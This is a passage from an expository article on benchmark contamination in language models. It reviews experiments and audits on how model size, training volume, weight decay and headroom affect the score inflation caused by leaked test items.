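The largest model gained more even though its dose, the test's share of its training data, was only a tenth of the smallest model's. At equal doses it would have had ten times as many copies, and its lead would probably have been even greater. The table also shows that the upper range is artificial, since at 100 copies the test makes up a fifth of the smallest model's training data.

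Unlike in the translation experiment, all models had the same amount of text per parameter, so the largest model read ten times as much text as the smallest. The researchers' formula for batch size implies that the largest model also trained for about 5,400 steps and the smallest for about 1,000. The smallest model spent the first 250 of its steps building up to its full learning rate. Some of the largest model's advantage may come from its longer training.

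To summarise the results, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted an equation to the loss:

L(C,R) = E(R) + C0(R)·C^(−α(R))

Here R is the number of copies and C is the computing used for training, roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. E is the floor that the loss would approach with unlimited computing, C0 sets how far above the floor the models start, and α sets how quickly they approach it. The researchers estimated E, C0 and α separately for each number of copies. The floor falls from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316. A model at the first floor would give the correct token an average probability of about 2.7% (a geometric mean), and a model at the second about 97%. The exponent α also rises with the number of copies, so the loss falls faster as computing increases when the test has leaked. Parameters and text grow together in this equation, so it cannot show which matters more.

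Almost all the models trained with one leaked copy had a lower loss than the estimated floor for clean training. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a single leaked copy can reduce loss more than infinite compute. This conclusion relies on extrapolating from five very small models. Much larger models predict competition maths far better than 2.7% per token, so the estimated floor is almost certainly too high. The reduction in loss from one copy is real, but the comparison with infinite compute is probably an artefact of the fit.

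To check whether the models had learned any maths, the researchers also reworded the problems while keeping the numbers, and separately changed the numbers while keeping the wording. With up to 316 copies, no model solved more than 0.04% of either set, or 2 problems in 5,000, so the entire gain was inflation. In the translation experiment, both models also improved on new sentences, but models this small could apparently learn only the exact text of the competition maths solutions.

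### Solution length and temperature

To reproduce a long solution from memory, a model has to get hundreds of tokens right in a row. Suppose it samples each token from its predicted probabilities and gives the correct one a probability of 99%. Its chance of reproducing a 100-token solution is 0.99^100, or 37%, and its chance for a 400-token solution is 2%. At 99.9% per token, the chances are 90% and 67%. A slight improvement in memory, whether from more copies or more parameters, can therefore raise the score a lot. This helps to explain the jump near 100 copies. It also means that a large effect of model size on scores may reflect a small difference in memory.

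In most of the models, the correct token became easier to predict further into the solution. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at token number t as E + A·t^(−α), with constants of its own for each model size and number of copies. Adding this up over a solution of T tokens gives the probability of reproducing all of it:

P(T) ≈ exp(−E(T−1) − A/(1−α)·(T^(1−α) − 1))

If E is well above zero, this probability shrinks exponentially as solutions get longer. If E is close to zero and α is below 1, it still shrinks towards zero, but more slowly. If α is above 1, it levels off, and the model can recite even very long solutions.

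The result also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely one. Scores hardly changed up to a temperature of 0.56. At temperature 1, the scores of models trained on 1,000 copies fell by a factor of 40, to the level of clean models, while scores with 10 copies or fewer only halved. The drop was larger for longer solutions. With 316 copies, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy between temperature 0 and 1 on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and practically all of it at 400 tokens. An evaluator who samples at temperature 1 could therefore miss most of the inflation and most of its link with model size.

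### What further training does to the advantage

Schaeffer and colleagues also trained models on up to 16 times the compute-optimal amount of text without adding more copies. The extra text lowered the test loss of clean models but raised it in heavily contaminated ones, because the copies became a smaller share of the training text. Extra text began to raise the loss at 32 copies in the 34M model, but at 1 copy in the 93M model. The researchers conclude that larger models lose the advantage of contamination more readily.

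This result can be reconciled with the evidence that larger models forget more slowly, although it seems to contradict it. The 34M model had probably memorised so little from 10 copies that more text could only help it, while the 93M model had already memorised something it could forget from one. The 93M model is also trained on almost three times as much new text at the same multiple of compute-optimal training. Still, the result shows that the advantage of size can disappear with more training, which is the main argument of those who think training volume matters more.

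Fine-tuning on MATH's separate set of training problems had a similar effect, lowering the test loss of models with fewer than 10 copies and raising it in models with more. On the renumbered problems, the same fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions. The models were apparently learning some maths while losing the memorised solutions.

### Whether the test fits

A rough calculation can check whether the smaller models gained less because they lacked the capacity to store the test. A clean model can already predict part of each solution and needs to memorise only the rest. At a loss of 3.594, the estimated floor for clean training, the rest amounts to about 5.2 bits per token, or 7.3 million bits for the test's 1.4 million tokens. The true figure is somewhat higher because the models had not reached the floor. The table shows how much of each model's capacity this would take. The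 last row uses the lower end of the range that Nguyen and colleagues found.

| Source of estimate | Bits per parameter | Share of capacity, 34M model | Share of capacity, 344M model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 6% | 0.6% |
| *Physics of Language Models* | 2 | 11% | 1.1% |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 27% | 2.7% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 0.5 | 43% | 4.2% |

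The test fits in every case, though there is some doubt about the smallest model only, because roughly 29 million of its 34 million parameters are in the tables that convert tokens into internal numbers and back. These tables are large because the models use the design of Qwen 3, which has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. If only the other 5 million parameters can store solutions, the test would fill 40% of their capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter, and it would not fit on the two lowest estimates. The largest model has about 170 million parameters outside these tables, which is plenty on any estimate.

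However, the test shares the model's capacity with everything else in the training data. If web text also contains about 5 bits per token that a model cannot predict, 20 tokens per parameter amount to 100 bits per parameter, almost 30 times the highest capacity estimate. The ratio is the same for small and large models. General patterns can account for much of this text, but a model cannot memorise all the details, so something must determine which ones it keeps.

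Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, studied this competition by mixing invented biographies into web text. For a given share of biographies, models below a certain size memorised almost none of them, while models somewhat above it memorised more than 60%. When biographies made up 20% of the data, a 70M-parameter model remembered practically nothing even after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

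Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack. Training reduces the average loss most when the model's capacity goes to whatever lowers the loss most per bit stored. Common patterns in web text fill a small model's capacity. A larger model has room left after storing most of those patterns, and the biographies may be the next best use of it. On this account, the share of biographies in the training data needed for a model to memorise them falls as a power of model size.

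Memorisation also depends on the number of items. Gu and colleagues found that their models memorised many more biographies when trained on only a random subset of them, because each remaining biography then appeared more often. These experiments used at least 320,000 biographies, whereas MATH has 5,000 problems. Even a small share of MATH in the training data therefore repeats each problem many times, which may be why the 344M model could memorise the test when MATH made up only 2% of the training data.

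Total capacity therefore probably did not limit most of the smaller models. A better explanation is that ordinary text leaves more capacity free in a larger model and, as Huang and colleagues found, overwrites less of what the model has learned from rare items. If so, the advantage of size should also depend on how much other text the model is trained on and how often the leaked items appear during training.

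## The view that training volume matters more than size

If ordinary text overwrites what a model has learned from rare items, enough ordinary text should erase a leaked test from a model of any size. Bordt and colleagues tested this by varying model size, the amount of training text and the number of copies of the leaked test items. Score inflation rose with model size and the number of copies but fell as the amount of training text increased, in some cases to zero. They conclude that a small leak may not affect the scores of many recent, heavily overtrained models.

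### Size, text and copies

The models had 124 million, 350 million, 774 million and 1.6 billion parameters and followed the design of GPT-3. The leaked questions came from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing how a described scene continues) and PiQA (everyday physical tasks). Every group of questions had the same mix of benchmarks. The team inserted the groups 4, 12, 32 or 144 times at random positions in the training text and measured inflation against the 10,000 held-out questions.

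This baseline works only if training on some of the questions does not help with the others. The team checked this with a model that scored over 97% on its leaked questions. On unseen questions it scored 42.2%, against 41.9% for a clean model, so unlike in the translation experiment, there was practically no real improvement to subtract. The web text already contained some questions, mostly from BoolQ, MMLU and ARC-Easy. The team left them in, so the experiment measures the effect of additional copies.

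When every model trained on the same 7 billion tokens, 4 copies of the test items inflated accuracy by 5 points in the 124M model and by 20 points in the 1.6B model. Among 124M models, the inflation shrank as the amount of training text grew. With 12 copies, it was 18 points at twice the compute-optimal amount of text and too small to distinguish from zero at 15 times the compute-optimal amount.

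Seven billion tokens is a long training run for the smallest model, at 56 tokens per parameter, but a very short one for the largest, at about 4. The compute-optimal runs remove this difference by giving every model about 20 tokens per parameter. The table shows results from these runs for the smallest and largest numbers of copies, with gains calculated before rounding.

| Model | Score on unseen questions | Score, 4 copies | Gain in points | Share of headroom | Score, 144 copies | Gain in points | Share of headroom |
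|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 42.2 | 48.1 | 5.9 | 10% | 96.5 | 54.2 | 94% |
| 350M | 44.7 | 55.7 | 11.0 | 20% | 95.5 | 50.8 | 92% |
| 774M | 49.2 | 64.8 | 15.6 | 31% | 96.1 | 46.9 | 92% |
| 1.6B | 52.1 | 67.6 | 15.6 | 32% | 95.4 | 43.3 | 90% |

With 4 copies, the gain in points grows with model size and then levels off, but with 144 copies it shrinks as size increases. Headroom, the room for improvement above the clean score, explains almost all of this reversal. Every model scores about 96 after 144 copies, so its gain is about 96 minus its clean score. From the smallest model to the largest, the clean score rises by 9.8 points and the gain falls by 10.9. The remaining difference of about one point could easily be chance, since the smallest groups had only 2,000 questions. As a share of headroom, the gain at 144 copies is nearly equal across models, because they have all memorised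 almost everything. At 4 copies, that share triples from the smallest model to the largest.

Most of that increase comes before 774 million parameters. The same is true at 12 copies, where the shares are 25%, 46%, 63% and 63%. The two largest models still get about a third of the questions wrong at 4 copies, so a ceiling on the score cannot explain the plateau. The 1.6B model was trained on twice as much text as the 774M model, so the same number of copies made up half as large a share of its data. This may have offset the effect of its extra parameters. The plateau could also be due to chance, because there was only one run at each size.

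### How quickly models forget a leak

To measure forgetting directly, the team leaked questions to a 124M model only while it trained on between one and two times the compute-optimal amount of text. After that, the model trained only on new web text. Scores on all the leaked groups were still inflated after another 2.5 billion tokens, but after about 12 billion none were, including those for the group with 144 copies.

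This result depended on training the model on new text. When the researchers instead trained it repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its advantage on the leaked questions shrank at first but then levelled off above zero. This may explain why Tirumala and colleagues, who made repeated passes over a small dataset, found that forgetting stops at a stable level.

It also matters that the copies stopped appearing in the training data. *Train Once, Answer All* describes a 1.5B model trained on leaked questions throughout a run of 210 billion tokens, seven times the compute-optimal amount. Four copies inflated the score by about 1 point, and 144 copies inflated it by 19. The 1.6B model in the table gained 15.6 and 43.3 points from the same numbers of copies. Seven times as much text therefore removed nearly all the inflation from 4 copies, but less than 60% of the inflation from 144.

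Bordt and colleagues then tested larger models by adding four copies of every question from four benchmarks to the training data of partly trained checkpoints of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, two open models. Average accuracy rose by 15 points in the 1B model and 17 in the 7B model. After both resumed training on ordinary text, the 1B model lost 96% of its gain within 1% of its remaining training, and the 7B model lost 87% within 13%. By then the 7B model's scores were no longer significantly inflated on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy, but they were still about 2 points too high on HellaSwag and PiQA.

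OLMo-7B has 5.9 times as many parameters as OLMo-1B, and it needed about 5.9 times as many tokens of new text to lose the same proportion of its gain from the leak. If this relationship holds generally, a larger model keeps its gain for longer than a smaller one when both train on the same text, but not when the training text grows in proportion to model size.

The initial gains support the same view, because the two models had gained almost the same number of points right after the leak, and the large difference appeared only as they forgot. But the 7B model presumably had less room to improve, so the two-point difference understates how much more it had memorised. Two models and one kind of leak are also limited evidence for a general rule.

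### Weight decay

Some forgetting comes from the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of text. AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, does two things at every step. It shrinks all the parameters by a tiny fraction, which is called weight decay, and then applies an update based on the current batch:

θ(t) = (1 − γ(t)·λ)·θ(t−1) − γ(t)·g(t)

Here θ stands for the parameters, γ for the learning rate, λ for the strength of weight decay and g for the direction of the update. The parameters at any moment are the sum of all earlier updates, so shrinking them also shrinks every update they contain. The share of an update from step s that survives at a later step t is the product of all the shrinking factors in between:

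w = (1 − γ(s+1)·λ) × (1 − γ(s+2)·λ) × … × (1 − γ(t)·λ)

Because 1 − x is never greater than e^(−x), this product is at most e^(−λ·γ_avg·T), where T is the number of steps in between and γ_avg is their average learning rate. So ln(1/ε) / (λ·γ_avg) steps are enough to reduce the surviving share to ε or less.

Wei and colleagues, for example, trained their Hubble models with a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that fell from 0.0004 to 0.00004, averaging about 0.00022. Each step therefore removed, on average, about 0.0022% of every earlier update. Over the 238,500 steps of the run on 500 billion tokens, the first update shrank to about 0.5% of its original size. Over the 48,000 steps of the run on 100 billion tokens, it shrank only to about 35%.

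A model may remember a text even after the original update has faded, since early updates affect all the later ones. Bordt and colleagues therefore compared the formula with how their contaminated 124M model forgot as they continued training it at four strengths of weight decay. Stronger decay made the model forget sooner, and in all four cases it forgot faster than the formula suggests. They propose treating the surviving share as an upper limit on how much a model remembers. By this measure, OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%, assuming Meta used a weight decay of 0.1.

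The limit is loose. Wei and colleagues trained a 1B model on 100 billion tokens and inserted the leaked material only during the first quarter of training. The final model showed no memorisation of it, although by the formula roughly a third to a half of the updates from that material should have survived. Training on new text must have caused most of the forgetting. Bordt and colleagues also found substantial, though somewhat slower, forgetting with weight decay switched off.

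Weight decay also cannot explain why larger models memorise more. The 1B and 8B Hubble models had the same learning rate, weight decay and number of steps, so the formula gives the same limit for both, but the 8B model memorised more.

Longer training does not necessarily make weight decay erase a larger share of the data either, because developers can adjust the settings. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, treat the final parameters as a moving average of past updates. They found that the best length for this average, measured in passes over the data, stays the same as models and datasets grow. Developers who follow this rule use weaker decay in longer runs, so the average covers the same fraction of training. *Power Lines* (2025) hypothesizes instead that the best fraction shrinks as tokens per parameter increase. In that case, overtrained models would forget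 a larger share of their data.

### Dilution and size in the Hubble models

In the Hubble experiment, Wei and colleagues also tested the effect of training volume on a larger model. They trained 8B models on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens with the same inserted material, about 80 million tokens including copies. The inserted material made up 0.08% of the training text in the shorter run and 0.016% in the longer one. At the same number of copies, the model trained on more text memorised less on nearly all tasks. The researchers conclude that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the whole corpus.

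Some of this difference on test questions may be due to headroom. The clean 8B model scored 28% on MMLU after 100 billion tokens and 54% after 500 billion, so a leak had much less room to raise the later score. But memorisation of book passages, which the team measured by loss, also fell, and test headroom cannot explain that.

To compare sizes, Wei and colleagues used the models trained on 500 billion tokens. One of their measures is the probability that a model has a lower loss on a randomly chosen leaked question than on a randomly chosen unseen one. A model that retains nothing from the leaked questions should score about 0.5, and one with a lower loss on every leaked question than on every unseen one scores 1. The results for MMLU were as follows.

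| Copies | 1B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A clean 8B model scored between 0.46 and 0.51 on the same groups of questions, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. But the larger differences are clear, and the contaminated 8B model memorized more from 16 copies than the 1B model did from 64. These figures measure memorization, which does not always raise a test score.

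They also do not isolate the effect of size. Wei and colleagues estimate that 500 billion tokens is 22 times the compute-optimal amount for the 1B model but only 3.7 times for the 8B model. The 1B model trained on 100 billion tokens would be a better match for the 8B model trained on 500 billion, because the two runs used about 83 and 60 tokens per parameter, respectively.

### Text per parameter in the translation experiment

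The translation experiment has the same confound. Its 325 billion training tokens come to about 325 tokens per parameter for the 1B model and 41 for the 8B model, or about 16 times and twice the compute-optimal amount. The 124M models of Bordt and colleagues covered almost exactly this range. Their size stayed the same, but their inflation from 12 copies fell from 18 points to nothing measurable as text per parameter increased. Taken alone, that result suggests that the difference in text per parameter could account for the whole threefold difference between the translation models.

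The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because in the 124M runs more training also meant a smaller dose and more new text between copies. The two translation models were trained on identical data, so their dose and spacing were the same. The leak that produced the threefold difference also came late in training, which left relatively little time for forgetting.

The translation experiment shows that a larger model trained on the same text can have more inflated scores. It doesn't show whether this would still be true if developers also increased the training text in proportion to model size.

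The compute-optimal runs suggest that, among small models, size still matters when text per parameter is equal. With 4 copies and about 20 tokens per parameter, inflation was 2.6 times as large in the 1.6B model as in the 124M model. It was four times as large when both were trained on 7 billion tokens. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the difference remains after equalising text per parameter. If the same proportion applied to the translation models, their inflation ratio would fall from 3.2 to about 2.3. This is only a rough guide, because the translation models were larger, had a different task and were trained well beyond the compute-optimal amount.

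Larger models may not keep gaining more from leaks after such long training. In the MATH experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues found that extra text began to reduce the benefit of a leak at fewer copies in larger models. With the same number of copies, the 1.5B model in *Train Once, Answer All* also had less inflation at seven times the compute-optimal amount of text than Bordt and colleagues' 124M model had at eight times. The 1.5B model had about twelve times as many parameters and nearly the same amount of text per parameter. The two models differed in design and training data, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would.

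Released model families often resemble the translation experiment, because developers train several sizes on similar amounts of text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a ratio of about 1,875 tokens per parameter for Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The same amount of text is about 214 tokens per parameter for a 70B model and 37 for a 405B model, so the largest model in such a family is also the least overtrained. If all the models were trained on the same leaked items, both explanations predict more memorisation in the largest one, and comparing the models' scores cannot show which is right.

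### Capacity and incentive

Small leaks can thus have large effects in some experiments and none in others. Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain this in *The Contamination Paradox* by combining model size and training volume. How much of a test a model memorises depends on its capacity (its number of parameters) and its incentive (how much memorising the test would reduce its training loss, relative to the total).

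A model tends to store whatever lowers its average training loss most, as in the knapsack comparison by Gu and colleagues. If leaked items make up a share d of the training data (the dose), and memorising them would lower their loss by an amount Δ, the average loss falls by d × Δ. The same number of copies can therefore matter a lot in a short run, where d is larger, and very little in a long one. *The Contamination Paradox* describes the result as a dose-response relation, in which the benchmark score is the response and model size affects how strongly the score depends on the dose.

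The compute-optimal results of Bordt and colleagues fit this account. The table lists conditions in which each question had a similar number of copies per billion tokens of training text.

| Model | Copies | Training text (billion tokens) | Copies per billion tokens | Share of headroom gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 10% |
| 350M | 12 | 7 | 1.7 | 46% |
| 774M | 32 | 15.5 | 2.1 | 86% |
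| 1.6B | 32 | 32 | 1.0 | 83% |

The effect of size is far larger at similar doses than at equal numbers of copies. The 1.6B model received a lower dose than the 124M model but gained eight times the share of headroom. This is partly because the larger model saw each question eight times as often, so the table cannot show how much parameter count alone contributes.

Inflation also depends on when the leaked copies appear in training, not only on dose and model size. When Bordt and colleagues confined 144 copies to an early part of the 124M model's training, no inflation remained after seven times the compute-optimal amount of text. When they spread the same number of copies over a run of eight times that amount, more than 19 points of inflation remained. Presumably, once the copies stop coming, retaining them no longer reduces the training loss, and new text can overwrite them.

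Parameter count is also only an approximate measure of capacity. Wei and colleagues trained three 1B models with 8, 16 and 32 layers, adjusting their widths to keep the parameter count roughly constant. The deeper models memorised slightly more.

Bordt and colleagues describe large training datasets as natural protection against accidental contamination. This follows from their experiments, which kept the number of copies fixed while the amount of text grew. In practice, a larger web crawl will probably also pick up more copies of a popular test, and a developer who trains on the same data several times repeats any leaked items in it. If copies increase as fast as the rest of the text, their share of the training data does not fall, and a larger model trained on that data has both more capacity and more copies to learn from.

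## The view that room for improvement decides: audits of released models

The experiments with planted leaks described so far used models of at most 8 billion parameters. Audits that compare a released model's scores on leaked and clean items have covered models of up to 405 billion. In such an audit, Singh and colleagues found that larger models gained more from leaks on some benchmarks and less on others. They attribute this difference to room for improvement, arguing that larger models make better use of leaked items as long as they still have points to gain.

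If auditors flag a share p of the items as contaminated, the estimated performance gain (the full score minus the clean score) works out as

estimated performance gain = p × (score on flagged items − score on clean items)

Suppose leaks are the only reason for the difference, and the model has memorised a fraction r of the flagged items. By the headroom argument in the first section, the difference is then r times the headroom:

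estimated performance gain = p × r × (100 − clean score)

If half of a benchmark's items are flagged, a model with a clean score of 50 that has memorised 40% of the flagged items gains 10 points. A larger model with a clean score of 80 would have to memorise every flagged item to gain as much. A larger model can therefore memorise a higher share r of the flagged items and still gain less, as happened with 144 copies in the experiment by Bordt and colleagues.

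### What counts as a match

Developers have used very different rules to flag contaminated test items. Singh and colleagues report that OpenAI flagged an item for GPT-3 if it shared a run of 8 to 13 words with the training data, while Google flagged one for PaLM if at least 70% of its eight-token runs appeared there. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a search tool for very large text collections, checks every 50-character stretch of a question and labels the item clean if under 20% of them occur in the collection and dirty if at least 80% do.

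The share of flagged items varies widely between audits. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) searched for runs of 13 words shared between 12 benchmarks and four training corpora, and found matches for under 0.3% of the items in nine of the benchmarks. Singh and colleagues flagged more than half the items in 8 of 13 benchmarks for Llama 1. Different rules for flagging items explain only part of this gap, since the audits also covered different corpora and the 2026 audit searched samples of up to a million documents from each of its four corpora.

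Singh and colleagues compared four rules. Three, from earlier audits, add up all the matching pieces of an item, even if they come from unrelated documents. The fourth, their own, counts only the longest unbroken match and divides its length by the item's length. With this longest-match rule, they found significant gains on 10 benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, where they found none with the other three.

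The minimum length of a match also affected the estimated gain. For the 65B Llama model on PIQA, the estimate never exceeded about 4 points with one of the older rules and a minimum of 10 tokens or more, but it was at least 10 points with the best rule for that benchmark and a minimum of 8 tokens. Ignoring matches that occurred only once in the training data also hid real differences in score.

Rules of this kind miss most reworded items. Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters on the equivalents of benchmark items that they had found in Olmo 3's data, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. The "clean" part of a benchmark may therefore contain many leaked items, which would make the estimated gain too small.

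### The ConTAM audit

In Singh and colleagues' Contamination Threshold Analysis Method (ConTAM), each item has a contamination score between 0 and 1. The method plots the estimated gain against the share of items flagged as the threshold moves. If the gain rises as that share grows, the model probably benefits from the newly flagged items, but if the gain falls, they are probably false alarms.

For each model and benchmark separately, the researchers choose the threshold with the highest ratio of the estimated gain to its standard error. The standard error is larger when few clean items are left.

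The ConTAM analysis covered four Llama 1 models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and three Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion. These models are obsolete, but the researchers could search their training data. For the 65B Llama model, the estimated gain from contamination was 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 on HumanEval. The gains for the largest Pythia models were roughly 2 to 8 points.

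Larger models gained more in about half of the combinations of model family and benchmark. Larger Llama models gained more on GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval, MMLU and, less clearly, BIG-Bench Hard. Larger Pythia models gained more on HumanEval, MBPP, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HellaSwag.

Larger Llama models gained less than smaller ones on TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions), HellaSwag, PIQA and COPA (choosing a likely cause or effect). Llama's scores were highest on these four benchmarks, so Singh and colleagues suspect the models had little room to improve. The results for the weaker Pythia models fit this explanation, since the larger ones gained more on TriviaQA and HellaSwag.

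Only one of the four benchmarks, TriviaQA, clearly shows the reversal. No rule found a significant gain on COPA for any model. The paper also lists HellaSwag and PIQA among the benchmarks where size made virtually no difference to the Llama models, so any decline there must be slight.

One GSM8K question has only a weak match in the training data. The problem is to find how many of 650 wheels are left after someone assembles 57 toy cars and 73 toy motorcycles. The closest training text includes "cars and 73 motorcycles", but with 84 cars. The 33B and 65B models answered correctly, and the 7B and 13B models did not. Singh and colleagues think the match is unlikely to be a false alarm, and take it as a sign that larger models can benefit from weaker leaks than smaller models can. The text may come from an altered version of the same problem. But larger models solve more maths problems anyway,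 and the matching words contain neither the method nor the answer.

### Two earlier audits of Llama models

Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, audited models without access to their training data. They searched the web for each question together with its correct answer, then checked whether those pages were in Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the training text for many models. A match could differ slightly in wording. The table shows how many more points each base Llama model scored on questions found with their answers than on clean ones. ARC is a school science test.

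| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | −0.3 | +3.3 | −4.6 |
| Llama 1 13B | +4.6 | +8.4 | −5.9 |
| Llama 1 30B | +5.5 | +5.0 | +4.2 |
| Llama 1 65B | −0.4 | +4.8 | +3.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | +3.6 | +4.4 | +3.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | +2.2 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +3.3 | +7.3 | +11.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models seem to benefit more from leaked questions, mainly because the 70B model gained more than the 7B one on HellaSwag and ARC. They found no consistent effect on MMLU across the models they tested, and the middle-sized models do not fit a simple trend. The groups of leaked questions were probably small, since the scores on them match whole numbers of correct answers out of 86 for MMLU, 110 for HellaSwag and 60 for ARC. With so few questions, each score has a standard error of roughly 4 to 6 points, so most of the differences in the table could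 be due to chance.

A second set of results in the paper's appendix contradicts the first on HellaSwag. In the second set, six of the seven models, including both the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2, score lower on the leaked questions than on the clean ones.

Meta's own audit in *Llama 2* (2023) used larger groups. It counted tokens as contaminated if they were part of a long match with the training data, allowing up to four mismatched tokens. Items with under 20% contaminated tokens counted as clean, and the rest are the flagged items in the table. Meta accepted a benchmark as affected only if scores on four overlapping groups of items, from the cleanest to the dirtiest, all differed significantly from the average in the expected direction. In the published results, only HellaSwag and the humanities part of MMLU met this standard at both model sizes.

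| Benchmark and model | Clean items | Flagged items | Difference | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, 7B | 70.5 | 81.3 | 10.8 | 37% |
| HellaSwag, 70B | 80.0 | 89.5 | 9.5 | 48% |
| MMLU humanities, 7B | 40.8 | 54.9 | 14.1 | 24% |
| MMLU humanities, 70B | 62.2 | 82.7 | 20.5 | 54% |

According to the paper, the 70B model appears to have benefited more. Measured in points, its difference is larger only on the humanities questions. On HellaSwag, the 7B model has a slightly larger difference, though 1.3 points is small enough to be chance. As a share of headroom, the 70B model's difference is larger on both, as one would expect if it had memorised more but had less room to improve.

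The two audits disagree about the humanities questions, although they cover the same models. Li and colleagues report an advantage of 13.7 points for Llama 2 7B and 13.5 for 70B, so size makes almost no difference. For Llama 1, the advantage they report rises from 0.5 points at 7B to 11.0 at 65B.

### Llama 3 at three sizes

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* adopts the estimated performance gain and flags items by the share of their tokens that fall in eight-token runs matching the training data. Of the 15 benchmarks with published estimates, MATH, SQuAD and WinoGrande show gains within 0.2 points of zero at every model size. The other 12 are shown below.

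| Benchmark | Share flagged | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 95% | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| WorldSense | 73% | −3.1 | −0.4 | 3.9 |
| SIQA | 63% | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| GSM8K | 41% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| AGIEval | 98% | 8.5 | 19.9 | 16.3 |
| QuAC | 99% | 2.4 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| BoolQ | 96% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 21% | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 30% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
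| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The 405B model gained the most on the first four benchmarks, and the 70B model gained the most on the next five. The 8B model gained the most on PIQA and Natural Questions and tied with the 70B model for the largest gain on HellaSwag. Many of these differences are only a few tenths of a point, and Meta gives no error margins for them.

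The largest differences between sizes mostly come from benchmarks with hardly any clean items. Only 2% of items were clean on AGIEval, a set of exam questions written for people, and 1% on QuAC, which asks questions about a passage. On a 1,000-item test with 2% clean items, the clean score would depend on 20 questions and have a standard error of about 11 points. Those few questions may also be unusual. On BIG-Bench Hard, the 405B model must have scored about 43 points lower on the clean 5% than on the rest. That benchmark mixes many kinds of task, so the gap could arise simply because the clean items come from the harder ones.

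On WorldSense, a reasoning test built from templates, the 8B model did worse on the flagged items, which is hard to explain as an effect of memorising them. Singh and colleagues note that template phrases such as "is to the left of the red ball" can cause false matches, as can stock phrases in maths problems.

### Easier items can imitate an effect of size

Leaked items may be easier to begin with, and there is direct evidence of this for some tests. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have an equivalent in Olmo 3's data. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues, 2025) examines sentences from LibriSpeech, a speech recognition test based on audiobooks. Pythia models predicted the sentences in their training data slightly better than the others. So did simple models based on counts of word sequences, which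 had been trained on neither group.

HellaSwag and PIQA have a further problem in the ConTAM audit, where a model's answer was the option to which it assigned the highest probability. Singh and colleagues suggest that a common phrase in the correct option can raise that option's probability even if the phrase appeared in the training data only in an unrelated document. The item would then count as contaminated and be easier to get right, even though it had not leaked.

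A difference in difficulty between flagged and clean items affects some models' results more than others. Suppose no model has memorised anything, but the flagged items are easier, so that each model's odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) are three times as high on them as on clean items.

| Invented model | Clean items | Flagged items | Difference | Share of headroom |
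|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 25 | 15 | 17% |
| Medium | 50 | 75 | 25 | 50% |
| Large | 90 | 96 | 6 | 64% |

The medium model seems to gain the most points, as in five of the Llama 3 benchmarks. The apparent gain would rise with size on a hard test, where all scores are low, and fall with size on an easy one. Singh and colleagues attribute this pattern to headroom, but here it appears without any leak. Dividing the apparent gain by headroom makes the problem worse, because the resulting share rises steadily with size.

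The same calculation applies to the Llama 2 results. On HellaSwag, the odds of a correct answer were 1.8 times as high on flagged items as on clean ones for the 7B model, and 2.1 times as high for the 70B model. Easier items could explain nearly all of that. On the humanities questions, the ratios were 1.8 and 2.9, or about 2.5 and 3.4 after a correction for guessing among four options. Flagged items that were easier by the same amount for both models would not explain that whole increase, so some of it may be a real effect of size. Larger models may also know more about widely discussed subjects, and questions on those subjects are the most likely to be on the web.

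### Thresholds chosen to find a gain

Choosing the threshold that gives the strongest result tends to exaggerate the effect of leaks. If leaks had no effect and an auditor tried ten independent thresholds, there would be about a 21% chance that at least one showed a gain of more than two standard errors. Real thresholds overlap heavily, so the true risk is lower, but the bias is always upward. Singh and colleagues also tried several rules and minimum lengths, and they warn that searching through unsuitable rules may select whichever one flags easy items.

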